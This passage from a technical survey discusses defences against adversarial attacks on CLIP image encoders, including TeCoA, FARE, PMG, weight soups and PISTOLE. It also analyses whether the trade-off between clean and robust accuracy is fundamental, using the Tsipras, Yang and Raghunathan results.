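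Mao and colleagues (2022) introduced TeCoA, the oldest of the usual remedies, in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*. TeCoA freezes the text encoder and adversarially trains the image encoder on labelled images, using the similarities fₖ as class scores. They report that this raised robust accuracy by an average of more than 31 points across ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

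TeCoA substantially lowers clean accuracy on datasets it was not trained on. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh et al., 2024) attributes this to TeCoA's loss, which only moves image embeddings towards or away from the fixed set of training-class captions and does not preserve their similarity to other captions.

Their alternative, FARE, uses neither labels nor captions. It keeps the new encoder's output on attacked images close to the original encoder's output on clean ones:

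min over φ of Σₓ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖² ],

where φ₀ is the original encoder. They prove that the similarity between an image and any caption then changes by at most 2/‖φ₀(x)‖ times the distance between the old and new outputs for that image. A small distance therefore protects all classes at once, including those outside the training data. Two epochs on ImageNet are enough, at about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP.

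PMG takes a middle course. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, keep TeCoA's loss and add two penalties. One is for class probabilities on attacked images that differ from the original CLIP's probabilities on the same images, and the other is for probabilities that differ between the attacked and clean versions of an image. They fine-tuned a CLIP ViT-B/32 on Tiny-ImageNet at ε = 1/255 and averaged its accuracy over 16 datasets:

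| Network | Clean | Robust, 10-step attack | Robust, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 59.98% | 17.38% | 1.74% |
| Nominal fine-tuning | 54.76% | 13.79% | not reported |
| TeCoA | 46.99% | 26.96% | 10.33% |
| PMG | 55.71% | 31.95% | 17.91% |

The first penalty mostly restores clean accuracy. Adding it to TeCoA raised clean accuracy from 46.99% to 58.28%. Adding the second then raised robust accuracy from 28.44% to 32.04% but lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points.

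Wang and colleagues also tried weight interpolation, following WiSE-FT, and report that PMG beat it on both clean and robust accuracy. They plot interpolation as a single point, so the comparison gives little information about other mixing weights. A network trained with PMG can also be used in a soup.

### Adding the two task vectors

Dong, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Tug-of-War No More*, built such a soup. They took a CLIP network fine-tuned on clean images, θ_nat, and one fine-tuned on attacked images, θ_rob, and added their task vectors τ_nat and τ_rob to the pretrained weights θ₀:

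θ(λ) = θ₀ + λτ_nat + (1 − λ)τ_rob.

Merging the two CLIP models with task vectors gives the ordinary soup λθ_nat + (1 − λ)θ_rob, where θ_nat and θ_rob are the weights of the normally and adversarially fine-tuned models. The merged models showed a nearly linear trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, and a method called PISTOLE was developed to improve on it.

The scores and formulas below come from PaperNotes' *Tug-of-War No More*, a third-party summary of the paper, so they may contain errors. For example, the summary gives PISTOLE's gain in robust accuracy as about 5.8%, but its table shows a rise from 45.74% to 47.65%, which is 1.9 points, or 4% in relative terms.

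The experiments used a CLIP ViT-L/14. The robust ingredient was a PMG network trained at ε = 2/255, and the evaluation used AutoAttack with the same budget. Here are the averages over 14 datasets. TGA is another method that builds on TeCoA, with extra losses on which parts of the image matter for the caption:

| Network | Clean | Robust | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 61.56% | 43.26% | 104.82 |
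| TGA | 62.11% | 45.19% | 107.30 |
| FARE | 65.50% | 42.97% | 108.47 |
| PMG | 64.46% | 45.74% | 110.20 |
| Plain addition | 66.57% | 44.54% | 111.11 |
| PISTOLE | 69.24% | 47.65% | 116.89 |

Plain addition already does fairly well, beating TeCoA and FARE on both clean and robust accuracy. Compared with PMG, the single network with the highest sum of the two scores, it gains 2.1 points of clean accuracy and loses 1.2 points of robust accuracy. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much one values each score, and a 0.9-point lead in the sum is weak evidence that it is.

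Plain addition is, however, clearly better than the straight-line baseline. PaperNotes does not list the natural parent's scores, but the comparison hardly depends on them. Suppose this parent has no robust accuracy, like the original CLIP under this attack. Even if it classified every clean image correctly, the line from it to the PMG network would give only 43.0% robust accuracy at plain addition's clean accuracy, compared with 44.5% for plain addition itself. A realistic clean accuracy for the natural parent is much lower. The original CLIP averages 73% on the 14 datasets that Nguyen and colleagues used, and with that figure the line gives 34% robust accuracy.

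The trade-off therefore cannot be "near-linear" along the whole path between the two parents. Near the robust end, the soup loses about 0.6 points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy gained, but the curve must become much steeper later to reach a parent with almost no robustness. It may still be nearly straight over the mixing weights that anyone would want to use.

### Why the trade-off might be nearly linear

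Dong and colleagues attribute the linear trade-off to plain addition, which treats all weights equally, whether they help both objectives or help one and harm the other. That can't be the full explanation, because WiSE-FT and the soups of Croce and colleagues also treat all weights equally, and some of them do much better than a linear trade-off would allow.

A second-order approximation helps to narrow it down. Let d = θ_nat − θ_rob, let L be the loss on either clean or attacked images, and let H be the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the weights. If L is roughly quadratic between the two networks, then

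L(θ(λ)) ≈ λL(θ_nat) + (1 − λ)L(θ_rob) − ½λ(1 − λ)·dᵀHd.

Without the last term, both losses would change linearly with λ, and plotting one against the other would give a straight line. Any advantage over that line requires upward curvature of the losses along d. A nearly linear trade-off suggests that this curvature is small for both losses, or that one loss curves up and the other down. This is only a rough guide to accuracy, which is not the same as loss, but it shows that equal weighting and a linear trade-off are separate matters.

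According to PaperNotes, the gradients of the clean and attacked losses agreed only moderately in direction, and agreed less as the attack budget grew. This suggests that some changes to the weights would help both objectives, while others would help one at the other's expense.

Research on merging networks for different tasks suggests two further causes. In *DisTaC*, Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP separately for eight image classification tasks and merged the resulting networks. In one experiment, they fine-tuned one network with ten times the usual learning rate, which made its task vector five to seven times longer. In another, they trained all eight with label smoothing, which makes a network's predictions less confident. With task arithmetic, which adds scaled task vectors, average accuracy for ViT-B/32 was 70.4% in the standard setting, 63.6% with task vectors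 of unequal length and 51.0% with less confident networks.

If two task vectors are orthogonal and the shorter is δ times as long as the other, the cosine of their sum with the longer vector is 1/√(1 + δ²), and with the shorter vector it is δ/√(1 + δ²). At δ = 1/6, these are 0.99 and 0.16, so the merged network moves almost entirely in the direction of the task with the longer vector.

The remedy, DisTaC, rescales a task vector and then briefly trains the rescaled network to reproduce the original network's predictions on unlabelled images. A temperature setting during training makes the new network more confident. DisTaC restored accuracy to 70.0% when task vectors had unequal lengths and to 63.6% when networks were unconfident. The experiments did not include adversarially trained networks, so applying these findings to them is an inference.

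The two task vectors probably do differ in length, since Wang and colleagues found that adversarial fine-tuning moved CLIP's weights further from their starting point than nominal fine-tuning did. If the robust task vector were twice as long as the natural one and orthogonal to it, a soup with λ = 0.2 would move eight times as far in the robust direction as in the natural one. With only two networks, this is easy to correct for. The difference in length changes which λ gives a particular balance, but a sweep over the whole range of λ still covers every network on the path.

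Low confidence is a more plausible problem. Adversarial training tends to make networks less confident, and on attacked images the right class often scores only slightly higher than the next one, so small changes to the weights can change many predictions. To test this, one could make the robust network more confident with DisTaC before merging, and check with a strong attack that it is still robust.

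### Masks that shrink conflicting changes

PISTOLE gives every weight in the network its own mixing weight. It computes them in three steps, without training either network further.

The first step estimates how sensitive each objective is to each weight. It takes the size of the gradient of the clean loss for every weight, divides by the largest value in the same layer, and raises the result to a power that compresses the range. This gives a number s_nat between 0 and 1 for each weight. The same procedure with the attacked loss gives s_rob. Each task vector then gets a mask based on the other objective's sensitivity:

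M_nat = (1 − s_rob)^κ and M_rob = (1 − s_nat)^κ, with κ ≥ 1.

M_nat shrinks the changes that nominal fine-tuning made to weights that strongly affect the loss on attacked images. With κ = 1, a weight with s_rob = 0.9 keeps a tenth of its change, and one with s_rob = 0.1 keeps nine tenths. To first order, a change's effect on the attacked loss is proportional to the gradient times the change. If the two changes were equal before masking, the first therefore had nine times the effect of the second, and after masking their effects are equal. The method also caps the sensitivities in each layer at a chosen quantile.

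A theorem in the paper bounds the first-order interference between the objectives after masking. The bound does not guarantee a better network. The masks depend on the size of the gradient but not its sign, so they also shrink useful changes, including those that would help both objectives.

The second step extends the estimate to a neighbourhood of each network. A gradient describes the loss only at one point, and a weight that looks harmless there may matter a great deal after a small move. PISTOLE therefore searches for damaging changes to the weights, much as RiFT does when it looks for a layer to fine-tune. It takes K steps of gradient ascent,

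θ⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ = Π(θ⁽ⁱ⁾ + βu⁽ⁱ⁾),

where u⁽ⁱ⁾ is the normalized gradient of the loss, β is the step size, and Π moves the result back into a ball around the starting network, with a radius proportional to the length of its weight vector. The search uses clean images for the natural network and attacked images for the robust one. The gradients from all the steps together determine the sensitivities.

The third step gives more influence to images whose predictions are easily disturbed. For an image x of class c, let p(θ) be the probability that the network assigns to the right class. The prediction criticality index is its average relative change under small random perturbations Δ of the weights:

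PCI = average of [p(θ + Δ) − p(θ)] / p(θ) ≈ (σ²/2) · tr(H_c) / p(θ).

Here σ² is the variance of each component of Δ and H_c is the matrix of second derivatives of p. The approximation follows from a Taylor expansion, whose first-order term averages to zero because Δ and −Δ are equally likely.

As PaperNotes gives it, the index is negative for fragile predictions made with high confidence. A prediction with 99% confidence can hardly improve, so if it is fragile, random perturbations lower it. The index is highest for images whose right class has a low probability that noise tends to raise, so the weighting would favour images that the network gets wrong. Finding fragile predictions in general would require the size of the change, regardless of its sign, and the paper may well use that instead.

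The final network is

θ = θ₀ + λ·M_nat ⊙ τ_nat + (1 − λ)·M_rob ⊙ τ_rob, with λ = 0.2,

where ⊙ multiplies weight by weight. The masks reduce both coefficients, so they no longer sum to 1, and the pretrained network makes up the difference. If a weight has M_nat = 0.5 and M_rob = 0.7, its final value is 10% from the natural network, 56% from the robust one and 34% from the original CLIP. PISTOLE is therefore a soup of three networks with different proportions for each weight.

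### What the masks contribute

The ablation adds the steps to plain addition:

| Version | Clean | Robust | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 66.57% | 44.54% | 111.11 |
| Masks | 67.78% | 45.69% | 113.47 |
| Masks and criticality index | 68.36% | 46.47% | 114.83 |
| Masks and perturbed weights | 67.64% | 47.11% | 114.75 |
| All three | 69.24% | 47.65% | 116.89 |

The masks alone bring robust accuracy back to the level of the PMG network, with clean accuracy 3.3 points higher. Searching the neighbourhood mainly helps robust accuracy. PaperNotes' description of the criticality index as mainly helping clean accuracy is true only when the index is combined with the search. When added to the masks alone, the index raised robust accuracy slightly more than clean accuracy.

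In another ablation, replacing the naturally fine-tuned network with the original CLIP lowered the sum only from 116.89 to 114.93. This replacement makes τ_nat zero, so PISTOLE only shrinks the robust task vector. That is WiSE-FT between CLIP and the PMG network, with a separate mixing weight for each parameter. It accounts for 4.7 of the 6.7 points by which PISTOLE beats PMG, so most of the improvement comes from moving partway back to the pretrained weights. The naturally fine-tuned network adds about 2 points.

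An ordinary WiSE-FT soup of CLIP and the PMG network, with a well-chosen mixing weight, is therefore the most informative baseline, but the summary lists no score for it. If its score were close to 114.93, the masks would matter much less than the ablation suggests.

The full method is also 1.9 points more robust than the PMG network that provides its robustness. This is plausible because the score averages results over many datasets, most of them presumably outside the training data. Fine-tuning on one dataset can damage features that are useful for others, and moving back towards CLIP can restore them for both attacked and clean images.

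PaperNotes reports that the merged network's loss was flattest at λ = 0.2, which was also the best setting, and presents this as support for the theory. But this evidence is a correlation over a few values of λ, and flatness was an unreliable guide for the CLIP soups discussed earlier.

PISTOLE avoids retraining, but the user still has to tune λ, κ, the compression power, the quantile for the cap, the number of search steps and the size of the neighbourhood. Changing λ takes almost no compute once the masks exist, but making the masks requires images and attacks on both networks.

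The advantage over single networks held for other CLIP sizes and larger attack budgets. With ViT-H/14, the sum was 126.06 for PISTOLE and 120.80 for FARE. The advantage also held when the merged encoder replaced the original in LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about images. The sum of clean and robust accuracy on a question-answering test was 110.6, compared with 104.8 for the best single method.

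### Where robustness sits in CLIP

PISTOLE's masks vary from weight to weight, but differences between layers may matter more. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the original CLIP with FARE and TeCoA networks. By a standard measure of similarity between layers, the first block of the robust networks resembled no layer of the original. The original's first block was most similar to blocks three to six of the robust networks, as if the early processing had moved deeper and something else had taken its place.

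They then replaced the modules of the original CLIP with those of a robust network, one after another, starting at the input. This is also a form of merging, with a mixing weight of 0 or 1 for each module. With FARE's weights, replacing only the layer that turns image patches into tokens raised accuracy on Caltech256, a dataset of everyday objects, from 0% to 55.0% under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255. Also replacing the attention module of the first block raised it to 80.7%, and replacing deeper modules added little more.

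These percentages look too high to be ordinary robust accuracies. Nguyen and colleagues measured 64.1% on the similar Caltech101 dataset for a fully fine-tuned FARE network under an attack of the same size. The difference might come from the choice of images or how the results are scaled. The finding that robustness is concentrated near the input is more reliable, since the same pattern appeared with TeCoA.

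Nie and colleagues also found that the filters of the first layer suppress fine detail, where small perturbations have most of their effect. The first attention block concentrates on blank areas of the image and responds to almost every image in the same way. The average cosine similarity between its output for a plain white image and its outputs for 500 random images was 0.95 in the FARE network and 0.37 in the original CLIP.

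The deeper layers help much less and do some harm. On ImageNet, the dataset used to fine-tune the robust network, replacing early modules raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy. On Flowers102, which was not used for fine-tuning, both scores gradually fell as the replacement went deeper. Nie and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to ImageNet in the layers that deal with meaning.

If this is right, uniform averaging is a poor way to combine the two networks. The merged model should have mostly robust weights near the input and mostly original weights in the deeper layers, but a single λ sets the same mix throughout. Increasing the robust network's share would dilute CLIP's deeper layers, while reducing it would weaken the early filters that provide most of the robustness. This conflict may partly explain why uniform averaging trades one score for the other, though nobody has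 shown that it makes the trade-off linear.

PISTOLE is poorly suited to exploiting the difference because it divides each layer's gradients by that layer's maximum, which removes most of the information about the layers' relative importance. A simple alternative would be to use two mixing coefficients, one for the first block and everything before it, and one for the rest. Comparing this with PISTOLE would show whether masks for individual weights are worth the added complexity.

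A defence that Nie and colleagues built on their analysis gives some indirect support. It freezes all of CLIP's weights, blurs the input slightly and adds a fixed component to the first block that imitates the robust attention pattern. Averaged over 16 datasets, its clean accuracy was 10.8 points higher than FARE's and its robust accuracy was 4.4 points higher. This suggests that at least some of the changes adversarial fine-tuning makes to the deeper layers are unnecessary.

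### Natural shifts among the 14 datasets

PaperNotes does not name the 14 datasets behind PISTOLE's averages. They are probably the ones that Nguyen and colleagues used, since the two papers share several authors and report similar baseline results. On Nguyen and colleagues' 14 datasets, TeCoA averages 61.4% clean and 44.9% robust accuracy, and FARE averages 67.5% and 43.3%. These are within about 2 points of the figures for PISTOLE's baselines.

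That list consists of ImageNet, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and 11 datasets with their own classes, such as flowers, aircraft, satellite images and tissue samples. Only ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are natural shifts as defined here. The 11 datasets with their own classes instead test whether CLIP can still recognize things it was not fine-tuned on. V2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C and Conflict Stimuli are missing. If PISTOLE was tested on the same datasets, the two natural shifts make up a seventh of its average. Their separate scores are not in the summary.

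Nguyen and colleagues do give separate scores for their ViT-L/14 networks, which they trained and attacked at ε = 2/255:

| Network | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet-R, clean | Sketch, clean | ImageNet, attacked | ImageNet-R, attacked | Sketch, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 87.9% | 59.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| TeCoA | 80.2% | 80.1% | 58.4% | 62.3% | 58.8% | 45.2% |
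| FARE | 74.2% | 85.5% | 59.7% | 46.1% | 56.5% | 38.3% |
| CARE | 80.7% | 83.8% | 61.3% | 64.2% | 65.1% | 48.9% |

Unlike the networks trained only on ImageNet, CLIP does not become more accurate on ImageNet-R or Sketch after adversarial training. TeCoA lowers accuracy on ImageNet-R by 7.8 points and FARE lowers it by 2.4, while accuracy on Sketch hardly changes. At a training budget of 4/255, both methods lower accuracy on both test sets. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a less accurate CLIP model. TeCoA, PMG, FARE and TGA lowered that model's accuracy by 9 to 17 points on ImageNet-R and by 3 to 13 on Sketch.

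The most likely reason is that CLIP was already trained on many drawings and paintings from the web and has little to gain from relying more on shape. Fine-tuning on photographs can also lower accuracy on ImageNet-R without any attacks, as it did for the networks that Buades and Lisani merged. Whether adversarial training helps with a natural shift therefore depends on both the starting network and the shift.

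CARE, in the last row of the table, merges two robust networks during training. Nguyen and colleagues argue that networks fine-tuned separately with TeCoA and FARE drift apart, which makes merging them afterwards unstable. They therefore train both at once and keep a running average of their weights, using Generalist's update rule. They add a penalty to each network's loss that keeps its outputs on clean images similar to the other's, instead of restarting both networks from the average.

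The merged model is more accurate than both TeCoA and FARE on attacked images from ImageNet, ImageNet-R and Sketch. It is also more accurate on clean images, except on ImageNet-R, where FARE is 1.7 points better. As with Generalist, some of the gain may come from averaging over time, which the two baselines lack.

Averaged over the 14 datasets, CARE has 64.8% clean and 49.3% robust accuracy, compared with 69.2% and 47.7% for PISTOLE. If both were tested on the same datasets, PISTOLE is more accurate on clean images and CARE is more accurate under attack. CARE has no nominal ingredient, which may explain its lower clean accuracy. It starts from the same pretrained weights, so one could merge it with CLIP or with a nominal network in the same way as PMG. On ImageNet-R, where the original CLIP is the most accurate on clean images, such a soup would probably need a large share of the pretrained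 weights.

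## Whether a smooth path shows that the trade-off is not fundamental

Zhao and colleagues took a barrier between nominal and adversarially trained networks as geometric evidence that robustness always has a price. When networks share a starting point, accuracy changes smoothly from one to the other, and it is tempting to draw the opposite conclusion, that the trade-off is not fundamental. That conclusion runs together three claims:

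- No classifier of any kind has both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy on a given kind of image, against a given threat model. This would be a limit of the data, and no training method could get around it.
- Such a classifier exists, but current training does not find it. This would be a limit of method.
- A nominal and a robust network lie in one connected region of weight space, so one can move between them without crossing a loss barrier. This is a fact of geometry.

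Soups and curves are evidence about geometry, so a path between two networks doesn't show whether a third network elsewhere would do better than both. A barrier doesn't show this either, since merely reordering a network's units can put a barrier between the original and the reordered version, even though both compute the same function. Finding out whether the data impose a limit requires theorems and measurements of the images themselves. Experiments with more data or new training methods show how much of the trade-off comes from the method.

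### A smooth path along a proved limit

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple classification problem in which the data do impose a limit. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has d + 1 features:

x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise;
x₂, …, x_d₊₁ are independent and normal, each with mean ηy and variance 1.

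The strong feature x₁ is right with probability p, for example 95%. Each weak feature is almost useless alone because η is small, but there are many of them. With η = 3/√d, the sign of their average is right 99.9% of the time.

An ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 2η can move the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy, so that the weak features all point to the wrong class. When d is large, this budget is tiny compared with x₁, which the attacker can hardly affect. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier has clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ, then

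robust accuracy ≤ δ · p/(1 − p).

The proof is short. Take an example whose strong feature is right. After the attack, it looks exactly like an unattacked example of the opposite class whose strong feature is wrong. The two have different labels, and no classifier can tell them apart. If a classifier gets a share e of the unattacked examples wrong, it gets the same share e of the attacked ones right. Let e′ be its error rate on unattacked examples whose strong feature is right. Then

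clean error = (1 − p)e + pe′ ≤ δ,
robust accuracy = pe + (1 − p)e′ ≤ δ · p/(1 − p),

where the last step uses p ≥ ½.

With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has δ = 0.01, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%. At 96% clean accuracy, the limit is 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. The theorem covers every classifier, even one trained on unlimited data.

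Now average two linear classifiers for this problem. One uses only x₁, with weight 1. The other ignores x₁ and gives each weak feature a weight of 1/√d. If w is the share of the weak-feature classifier, the soup predicts the sign of

(1 − w)x₁ + wz, where z = (x₂ + … + x_d₊₁)/√d.

The sum z is normal with variance 1. Its mean is 3y on unattacked examples and −3y on attacked ones. The scores then follow from the normal distribution. Here they are for p = 0.95 and d large enough that the attack on x₁ is negligible:

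| w | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Theorem's limit on robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 0.15 | 95.0% | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| 0.2 | 95.8% | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| 0.25 | 97.5% | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| 0.3 | 98.7% | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| 0.4 | 99.7% | 6.3% | 6.4% |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 2.6% |

Both scores change smoothly with w, and the path has no loss barrier. The usual losses are convex in a linear classifier's weights, and they remain convex under attack because the maximum of convex functions is convex. A soup's loss on either clean or attacked data therefore never exceeds the weighted average of its parents' losses.

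The geometry is about as favourable as it could be, but the soups up to w = 0.5 still lie almost exactly on the proved limit. A smooth path alone therefore does not disprove a fundamental trade-off.

A soup can also beat the straight-line baseline even if the trade-off is fundamental. At w = 0.3, the soup has 24.0% robust accuracy, while a random choice between its parents with the same clean accuracy would have 22.1%. The soup can beat the line because the weak-feature classifier falls short of the limit. Likewise, the soups of the two-token network that beat the line between its modes show that the line is not the frontier, but not where the frontier is.

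### Whether real images have such a limit

Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same mechanism in handwritten digits, using linear classifiers that separate fives from sevens. They expected a pixel to be useful under attack only if its correlation with the label is at least about ε. They used standard training on the most strongly correlated pixels and then added weaker ones. Beyond a certain point, each addition raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness. Real images contain features that help accuracy and are easy to attack, but this does not show that a better classifier would need them.

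Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that one could. They call a distribution r-separated if any two images of different classes are at least 2r apart. For such a distribution, they define a score for each class i,

f(x)ᵢ = (distance from x to the nearest possible image of class i) / r,

and predict the class with the lowest score. An image of class y has a score of 0 for its own class and at least 2 for every other. A perturbation of size r changes each score by at most 1, so no other class can overtake the right one. This classifier is perfectly accurate, and perfectly robust to perturbations smaller than r.

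They then measured the separation of four datasets in the ℓ∞ norm. Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet grouped into a few broad classes:

| Dataset | Usual budget ε | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance between a test image and a training image of another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 7.4 × ε | 8.1 × ε |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 6.8 × ε | 7.1 × ε |
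| SVHN | 0.031 | 3.0 × ε | 3.5 × ε |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 36 × ε | 45 × ε |

All the distances are more than twice the budget, excluding a handful of duplicates and very noisy images. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification.

The measurements are weaker evidence than they look. The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest difference in any single colour value, and two different photographs almost always differ a lot in at least one value, whatever they show.

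Samples from the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test. If d = 10,000, then ε = 0.06. In a sample of 50,000 examples, it is practically certain that every two examples differ by more than 3 in some weak feature, which is 50 times the attacker's budget. The sample is widely separated, but no classifier can be both very accurate and robust on the distribution.

Yang and colleagues respond that the theorem's distribution is not r-separated, because the normal distributions of the two classes overlap. That is correct, but a finite sample in many dimensions does not reveal the overlap. They acknowledge that their result does not guarantee accuracy and robustness on the whole distribution unless the datasets represent it well. The classifier in their proof also needs the distance to every possible image of a class, so one could not train it.

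Human vision is better evidence that an accurate and robust classifier exists. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that adversarial perturbations are usually too small for people to notice, so people classify attacked images as accurately as clean ones.

Tsipras and colleagues had already raised a difficulty with this argument. Networks score higher than people on some benchmarks, possibly because they use fragile features that people ignore. Human vision shows that a classifier can be both robust and as accurate as a person, but the last few points of clean accuracy might still depend on fragile features. The dispute is about those few points, since adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of the ViT-B/16 by only 5.76 points. Volkov and colleagues found that about 12% of ImageNet's validation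 labels are wrong, so some of those points may not reflect better recognition.

### How much of the trade-off comes from limited data

Yang and colleagues' training results are more convincing than their distance measurements. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.8% of its training images correctly, and 93.5% under attack. On test images, the figures were 83.5% and 43.5%. The network can therefore represent a function that is accurate and robust on 50,000 images, but this mostly doesn't carry over to new images.

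Better generalization can improve both clean and robust accuracy. On SVHN, Yang and colleagues added dropout, which switches off random units during training, to TRADES with a penalty weight of 3. Clean accuracy rose from 91.85% to 94.10%, and robust accuracy against ten steps of projected gradient descent rose from 54.37% to 62.41%. A nominal network with dropout had 96.66% clean accuracy, so adding dropout to TRADES closed almost half of the original 4.8-point gap without any new data. Dropout helped less on CIFAR-10.

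Raghunathan and colleagues explain how a trade-off can arise from limited data even when a perfect predictor exists. They study linear regression without noise, where the correct output for an input x is always x·θ*. When several weight vectors fit the training data, the method picks the shortest one.

Suppose θ* = (1, 0, 1) and the only training input is (0, 0, 1). The shortest solution is (0, 0, 1), which is wrong only in its first component. Adding the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct answer, 1, changes the shortest solution to (½, ½, 1). This halves the error in the first component but adds an error of ½ in the second. If the features are uncorrelated with mean zero and variances λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃, the expected squared error on new inputs changes from λ₁ to ¼(λ₁ + λ₂), so it increases whenever λ₂ > 3λ₁.

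The added example made the predictions worse even though its label was correct, and adversarial training adds many examples whose labels are meant to stay correct. With enough data in every direction, both methods would find θ* and the problem would disappear. Consistent with this, the gap in clean accuracy between nominal and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 shrank as the number of labelled images grew.

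Their remedy, robust self-training, first trains a nominal network and uses it to label extra images. It then trains a new network on all the images, including attacked versions. For noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, they prove that this never raises the clean error above that of nominal training, and that the attacked error equals the clean error. They tested it with a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, using 500,000 unlabelled images and 20 attack steps at ε = 8/255:

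| Training | Clean, labelled images only | Robust, labelled images only | Clean, with unlabelled images | Robust, with unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 95.2% | 0.8% | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% | 89.7% | 63.1% |

For adversarial training, the gap to a nominal network trained on the same data fell from 7.9 to 4.6 points, while robust accuracy rose by almost 13 points. This is good evidence that a large part of the usual trade-off comes from limits of the method, but it doesn't show whether enough data would also eliminate the remaining 4.6-point gap.

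In experiments by Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, adversarial training raised clean accuracy when the training set was small, especially on MNIST, and lowered it when the set was large. The two trends may be different parts of the same curve. In a theoretical analysis that Raghunathan and colleagues discuss, Min and colleagues (2020) found that if the attacker is weak, the gap first grows and then shrinks with more data, but if the attacker is strong enough to change the true answer, the gap persists even with unlimited data.

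*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also concludes that the difficulty is learning robust classifiers that generalize, and stresses that the amount of training data is important. It studies networks whose outputs provably cannot change faster than their inputs, which makes a guaranteed lower bound on robust accuracy easy to compute.

### A conflict with natural shifts

More images from the same source may not help with natural shifts. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) distinguishes core features, which determine the right answer, from spurious features, which only correlate with it in the training data. The background of a photograph is a typical spurious feature.

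They analyse linear regression in which the answer depends only on core features, plus some noise. For normally distributed inputs, the expected squared error under an ℓp attack is

c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖_q)², with c₁ = √(2/π), c₂ = 1 − 2/π and 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Here σ² is the error without an attack. Nominal training minimizes σ² and, with unlimited data, uses only the core features. Adversarial training also has to keep ‖θ‖_q small, because that norm determines how far an attacker can move the prediction.

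To see why this can favour spurious features, suppose that one is nearly a copy of a core feature in the training data. Giving each a weight of ½ predicts about as well as giving the core feature a weight of 1. But splitting the weight lowers the relevant norm from 1 to 0.71 against an ℓ2 attacker and to 0.5 against an ℓ1 attacker, because the attacker now has to divide the budget between two features.

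Against an ℓ∞ attacker, who can change every feature at once, splitting the weight between the core and spurious features has no advantage, because the norm stays at 1. But if the spurious feature varies three times as much as the core one, a weight of ⅓ on the spurious feature alone has the same effect and reduces the norm to ⅓. ℓ∞ training therefore favours spurious features when they are large compared with the core ones.

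If the correlation breaks at test time, the weight on spurious features causes errors. In simulations with two core and three spurious features, predictors that used all five features were consistently more vulnerable to such shifts than predictors that used only the core features.

Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets, covering two network sizes, two norms and five budgets per norm. Their ratio of ImageNet-C accuracy to ImageNet accuracy was about the same as for nominal networks. The blur and noise in ImageNet-C affect an object and its background alike, so they leave the correlation between the two intact. On ObjectNet, which changes backgrounds, viewpoints and rotations, the adversarially trained networks had a lower ratio of ObjectNet accuracy to ImageNet accuracy than the nominal networks.

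They also used ImageNet-9, which shows objects on backgrounds from either their own class or a random one. Nine of the ten ℓ2-trained networks lost more accuracy from random backgrounds than nominal networks did, compared with only five of the ten ℓ∞-trained ones. For a ResNet-50 trained with a large ℓ2 budget, the relative drop was 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for its nominal counterpart. On Waterbirds, which places land birds and water birds on matching or mismatched backgrounds, all the ℓ2-trained networks and 60% of the ℓ∞-trained ones lost more accuracy than the nominal networks.

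The effect is convincing for ℓ2 training but much less so for ℓ∞ training, which most of the soups use. The finding on corruptions may not extend to transformers. For the ViT-B/16 networks of Rebuffi and colleagues, adversarial training lowered the ratio of ImageNet-C accuracy to clean accuracy from 78% to 72%.

Texture is also a spurious feature, yet adversarial training seems to reduce reliance on it. Scale may explain this, which would fit the theory. Small perturbations can overwrite the fine detail of texture, whereas a background of water or grass covers much of the image and is harder to disguise. If so, adversarial training would help with some natural shifts and harm others for the same reason, which matches the mixed results on the ImageNet variants. Moayeri and colleagues did not test this explanation.

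The linear model provides another smooth path between conflicting goals. Averaging the adversarially trained predictor with the nominal one shrinks the spurious weights in proportion to the nominal predictor's share of the average, and both losses are again convex. Still, one predictor best resists attacks on the training distribution and a different one best withstands the shift. This conflict depends on the training data, and training on photographs with more varied backgrounds should weaken it.

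### What would count against a limit

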